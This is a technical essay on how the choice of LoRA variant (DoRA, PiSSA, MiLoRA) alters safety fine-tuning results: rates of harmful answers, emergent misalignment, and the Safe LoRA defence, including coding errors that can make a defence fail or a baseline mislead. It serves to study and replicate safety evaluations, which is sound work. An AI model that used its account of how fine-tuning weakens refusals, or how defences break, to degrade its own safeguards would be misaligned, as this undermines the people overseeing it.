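A change of variant could more easily overturn conclusions about small effects. After training on commonsense questions at rank 16, Llama-2-chat-7B answered 7.8% of harmful requests with LoRA and 2.9% with DoRA. If those were the true rates and a researcher tested either model on only 50 requests, the chance of seeing no harmful responses would be 0.922⁵⁰, or about 2%, for LoRA and 0.971⁵⁰, or about 23%, for DoRA. A researcher who used only DoRA might well report that the training was harmless.

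Repeating an experiment with other LoRA variants matters more when it finds no effect than when it finds a large effect. A finding of no effect also needs to be reported with a task score, especially with VeRA, because the model may have learned very little.

The evidence on whether a change of variant would affect emergent misalignment is indirect. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment with plain LoRA at ranks 1 and 32, and with rsLoRA. It would be surprising if DoRA or PiSSA prevented it altogether, but this is an inference from those results.

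### How large the effect is

Changing the variant could easily change the size of an effect, by up to about a factor of two in the SaLoRA experiments, but so could changing the rank, batch size or learning rate. A statement such as "training on this dataset raises the harmful response rate by 24 points" therefore describes only one set-up. The evidence doesn't show that variants are an unusually large source of variation, and some of their apparent effect probably comes from poorly matched learning rates. But an experimenter who needs the number to estimate a risk or set a limit should measure it with the adapter and settings that people will use.

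### Which dataset or defence comes first

Changing the variant can greatly change harmful response rates without changing which datasets rank as most damaging. If PiSSA added ten percentage points to the rate for every dataset, the ranking would stay the same. Two datasets would swap places only if the variant's effects on them differed by more than the original gap between their rates.

As a rough check using the SaLoRA results, the table gives the harmful response rate of Llama-2-chat-7B after training on Alpaca minus its rate after training on commonsense questions.

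| Adapter | Gap at rank 16 | Gap at rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 15.9 points | 25.9 points |
| DoRA | 20.8 points | 17.5 points |
| PiSSA | 25.9 points | 26.3 points |

Alpaca did more damage in all six cases. At the same rank, replacing LoRA with a variant changed the gap by 0.4 to 10.0 points. These changes include noise, since the results may come from single runs, but they suggest that a 20-point lead would remain after a change of variant and a 5-point lead might not.

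Rankings of defences look more fragile, because some defences depend on the form of the adapter. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared Safe LoRA, their method for editing a trained LoRA update, with two defences that add safety examples to the training data. Researchers can add safety examples with any variant, but Safe LoRA needs changes before it works correctly with PiSSA or DoRA, so a coding mistake could reverse the ranking.

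Safe LoRA's benefit also varies when the adapter stays the same. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate plain LoRA checkpoint with the safest Safe LoRA checkpoint. On Qwen3-4B trained on maths, Safe LoRA was more accurate and had a lower harmful response rate (6.6%, against 8.5% for LoRA). On Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, Safe LoRA was ten points less accurate and had a higher harmful response rate (6.6%, against 5.7%). The ranking changed between two models of the same family, so there is little reason to expect it to hold across variants.

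### What in the weights causes it

A change of variant is most likely to overturn claims about mechanism, because the variants differ most clearly in how they alter the weights. When the dominant components of Qwen's matrices were restored, the model trained with LoRA kept almost all of its maths accuracy, while the one trained with PiSSA lost nearly all of it. If a safety researcher trained a model with PiSSA and found that a harmful behaviour depended on the dominant components, that dependence might be due more to where PiSSA changes the weights than to the behaviour itself.

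Singular values pose a similar problem. On Llama, Li, Lu and Liu found that the change in singular values was about 11% as large as the whole weight change with MiLoRA, compared with 3 to 4% for LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA. But when they reset the singular values to their pretrained values at the largest adapter sizes, every method's task score stayed within one point. A study of MiLoRA models could easily overstate the importance of this difference, which had almost no effect on performance at the trained task.

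An adapter's rank can also determine part of an experiment's result in advance. With plain LoRA at rank one, the change to each matrix has a single output direction whatever the data, so finding only one direction is uninformative. Finding that one direction per matrix is enough to cause emergent misalignment is still informative, because the training could have failed to cause it. At the same rank setting, PiSSA's net update can have rank two and DoRA's can have full rank.

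Some claims of this kind don't depend on the variant. For all six methods that Li, Lu and Liu tested, restoring the dominant components reduced forgetting more than restoring any others. Nobody knows whether the loss of refusals would also follow the same pattern across methods or would vary by method, as task learning did.

### Switching off the adapter after PiSSA

Some errors can overturn a conclusion even if two variants would have produced equally safe models. Plain LoRA keeps W0 unchanged in memory, so an experimenter can recover the original model at any time by switching the adapter off. Hugging Face's documentation page *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* recommends disabling all adapters for "base model inference", meaning generating text with the original model.

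Switching off a PiSSA adapter does not restore the original model, because it leaves only the frozen residual, W0 − sB0A0. For example, if the original matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), the residual has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The original matrix turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4), while the residual turns it into (0, 0). In a real model, every adapted matrix would lose its strongest components at once.

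Hugging Face's documentation for LoRA in its PEFT library supports this reading. It contrasts PiSSA with another method that needs no "residual subtraction on the base weight". It also says that OLoRA "mutates the weights" before training and that LoRA-GA modifies the base weights. Yet its general instructions say that unloading or deleting an adapter returns the user to the base model. These statements and the layer's formula suggest that a PiSSA user would get the residual instead. *pissa_init.py*, a script posted on Hugging Face, is consistent with this inference. After setting up PiSSA, it unloads the adapter and saves what remains as a new base model for later training.

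MiLoRA has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. With the adapter switched off, the weights lack only the smallest singular components of W0, so the model would probably still write fluently. DoRA, LoRA+, rsLoRA and VeRA leave W0 unchanged, so switching them off restores the original model.

A broken baseline can reverse a safety finding. Hsu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals. By that measure, every attack succeeds on a model that writes gibberish. If an experimenter used PiSSA's residual weights as the "before" model, fine-tuning would appear to have made a dangerous model safe.

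### Penalties that use a reference model

The same mistake can affect training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It compares the model being trained, π, with a fixed reference model, πref:

```
margin = [log π(preferred) − log πref(preferred)]
       − [log π(rejected)  − log πref(rejected)]
loss   = −log σ(β · margin)
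```

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the margin counts. The reference is normally the model before training. To save memory, programs can use one copy of the weights for both models. PyTorch's torchtune page *disable_adapter* suggests switching off the adapter to get the reference.

With plain LoRA, the model being trained and the reference model are identical at the start, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. As an invented example, suppose the original model gives a preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and a rejected answer −60, while PiSSA's residual gives them −200 and −190. The margin is then 150 − 130 = 20 before any training. If β is 0.1, the loss is 0.127, and the gradient from this pair is about a quarter of what it would be with plain LoRA. For other pairs, the gradient would be too large. Reinforcement learning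 that penalizes distance from the reference would have a similar problem, because the penalty would pull the model towards the damaged residual.

The remedy is to load a separate, unmodified copy of the original model as the reference. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the trainer uses a reference model if the user supplies one, and otherwise uses the model's state before training. With PiSSA, code that recreates that state by disabling the adapter would produce the wrong weights. If training uses the standard loss and no dropout, a starting loss far from 0.693 is a warning sign.

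Saved adapters need similar care, because adding a PiSSA adapter to the original W0 includes the starting piece twice. In the small matrix, adding an adapter that had learned nothing would give rows (5, 3) and (3, 5) and double the larger singular value from 4 to 8. The damage could be mistaken for severe forgetting or a collapse of refusals. With MiLoRA, it might be slight enough to be mistaken for an ordinary effect of fine-tuning.

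PEFT can avoid this by converting the adapter to plain LoRA when saving it. The converted adapter stores the net update, which takes twice the rank. BenjaminBossan (2024), in *ENH*, a change to PEFT's code, notes that the saved rank and alpha must therefore change. For example, the saved settings for a model trained at rank 16 will list a rank of 32.

### Safe LoRA and the wrong update

A related mistake is to treat the product BA, with or without its scale, as what the model learned. With PiSSA, the product is large before training begins. With DoRA, it can be zero even after training has changed the weight matrix, because the column magnitudes can change the matrix by themselves. This mistake could undermine a defence such as Safe LoRA.

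Hsu and colleagues start from two public versions of a model, a base version that only predicts text and a chat version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each layer they compute the alignment matrix V, the chat weights minus the base weights. They assume that V captures directions related to safety. After LoRA training, they compute

```
ΔW = BA
C  = V·Vᵀ / (size of V)
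```

and compare ΔW with C·ΔW. If their similarity, measured as a cosine, is below a chosen threshold, C·ΔW replaces ΔW in that layer. No further training or data is needed. About 11% of the layers needed this treatment in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one test they trained the Llama-2 model on 100 harmful examples, and its average harmfulness with the defence was 1.055 on a scale from 1 to 5.

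The formula for C is a fast substitute for the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. The exact version scored 1.18 in the same test. This is odd, because if V is square and has full rank, the exact projection is the identity matrix and would leave ΔW unchanged. Perhaps the alignment matrices had lower rank, or rounding affected the inverse.

The fast version also rescales the update, multiplying each direction by the square of V's singular value in that direction, divided by V's Frobenius norm. If V had 100 singular values of 0.1, its norm would be 1 and C would shrink the update a hundredfold. Some of Safe LoRA's protection may therefore come from nearly removing the update in certain layers.

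Now apply it to PiSSA. Take the small matrix again, with V equal to 1 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere, so that C keeps the first row of an update and deletes the second. Suppose training has changed nothing. The net update is zero and the defence should do nothing, but BA still holds PiSSA's starting piece, with a 2 in every entry. Its cosine with C·BA is 0.71. If the threshold is higher than that, the code deletes the second row of BA, and the layer becomes

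```
|  1  -1 |     | 2  2 |     |  3  1 |
| -1   1 |  +  | 0  0 |  =  | -1  1 |
```

The second row should be (1, 3). The defence has removed part of the pretrained model, and where C shrinks the product to almost nothing, little more than the residual would remain. A researcher might conclude that Safe LoRA ruins models trained with PiSSA, when the actual error was that the code treated the whole product as the update.

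With DoRA, Safe LoRA's code would do too little. If training had changed only the magnitudes, the code would have nothing to project, and the whole change would remain. The researcher might then conclude that DoRA resists the defence.

To solve both problems, one can merge the adapter, subtract W0 and apply the projection to the difference. The result still fits in a LoRA adapter of rank 2r for PiSSA, but for DoRA it generally has full rank, so one has to save the whole matrix. One would also need to choose the threshold again, since a value chosen for plain LoRA may not suit another variant's updates. Li, Si and colleagues already criticize Safe LoRA for depending on its settings.

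### How to repeat a safety experiment with another variant

A replication should first reproduce the original result with plain LoRA at its original settings. If that fails, a different result with DoRA or PiSSA is hard to attribute to the variant. Every method should then train on the same data for the same number of steps, adapt the same matrices and have about the same number of trainable parameters. Only 25 of the 64 papers in Li, Lu and Liu's audit established all the applicable conditions of this kind.

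Each method needs its own search over learning rates, say six values, each about three times the last. If the best rate is at either end of the range, the search should extend further in that direction. The experimenter should choose the rate by performance on held-out examples of the training task, not by the safety score. For emergent misalignment, where the task is to imitate bad answers, the experimenter could use the loss on held-out bad answers.

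Choosing a learning rate by safety score favours runs that learned little or scored well by chance. If six learning rates were equally safe and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, then with one run at each, the safest-looking run would on average appear 6.3 points safer than it was.

Learning rates that give almost the same task score can cause different amounts of forgetting, and they may also weaken refusals by different amounts. Experimenters should therefore report safety results for every learning rate they try. Readers can then also compare two methods using runs in which both learned the same amount.

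The final comparison should use seeds that were not used to choose the learning rate. For each run, a report should give the gain on the task, the amount of forgetting, the harmful response rate and a check that the answers are coherent. The settings for generating text should stay fixed, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite evidence that the sampling temperature alone can substantially affect safety measurements.

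Two quick tests before training catch most of the errors described above. The model should give the same outputs as a fresh copy of the original, both with the adapter on and with it off. If the outputs differ with the adapter off, the experimenter needs to use the fresh copy as the baseline.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a published experiment used LoRA and found that a harmless dataset raised the harmful response rate by 20 points. A second team wants to know whether PiSSA would give a different figure, and would care about a gap of 6 points. In pilot runs, each method's rate has a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds.

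The team wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The usual approximation for the number of seeds per method is

```
n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 5² / 6² ≈ 10.9
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the gap. The team needs about 11 seeds per method, or 12 when the standard deviation has to be estimated. With three seeds per method, a common choice, that chance would be at most about 31%. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 44 seeds per method.

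A team can use fewer seeds if it tests with more requests. If the harmful response rate is near 20% and the team uses 156 requests, chance in individual responses could contribute up to 3.2 of the 5 points of variation. With 1,840 requests, the team might need only about seven seeds. Adding more requests can't lower that number much further, because the rest of the variation comes from training.

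Searching six learning rates with three seeds each takes 36 runs for the two methods, and the final comparison takes another 22. One of the emergent misalignment studies reports 20 to 75 minutes per run, which would put the total between 19 and 73 GPU hours. That is a small amount of compute for a result that others will rely on, though it is a lot for a side experiment.

Suppose the 22 final runs give average rises of 20 points with LoRA and 26 with PiSSA, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 1.6 to 10.4 points. The original claim that the dataset weakens refusals then holds with both methods, but the 20-point figure applies only to LoRA. With three seeds per method, the same averages would not have established which method gives the larger rise, but reporting that the variant made no difference would have been wrong.

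The team would still not know why PiSSA did worse, but the team's learning-rate search can help. If some LoRA runs at higher learning rates forgot as much as PiSSA and also reached a 26-point rise, PiSSA may have had the same effect as stronger training. If no LoRA run with that much forgetting came close to a 26-point rise, the difference would be harder to explain by forgetting, and the team would have a reason to look at which refusals each method lost.
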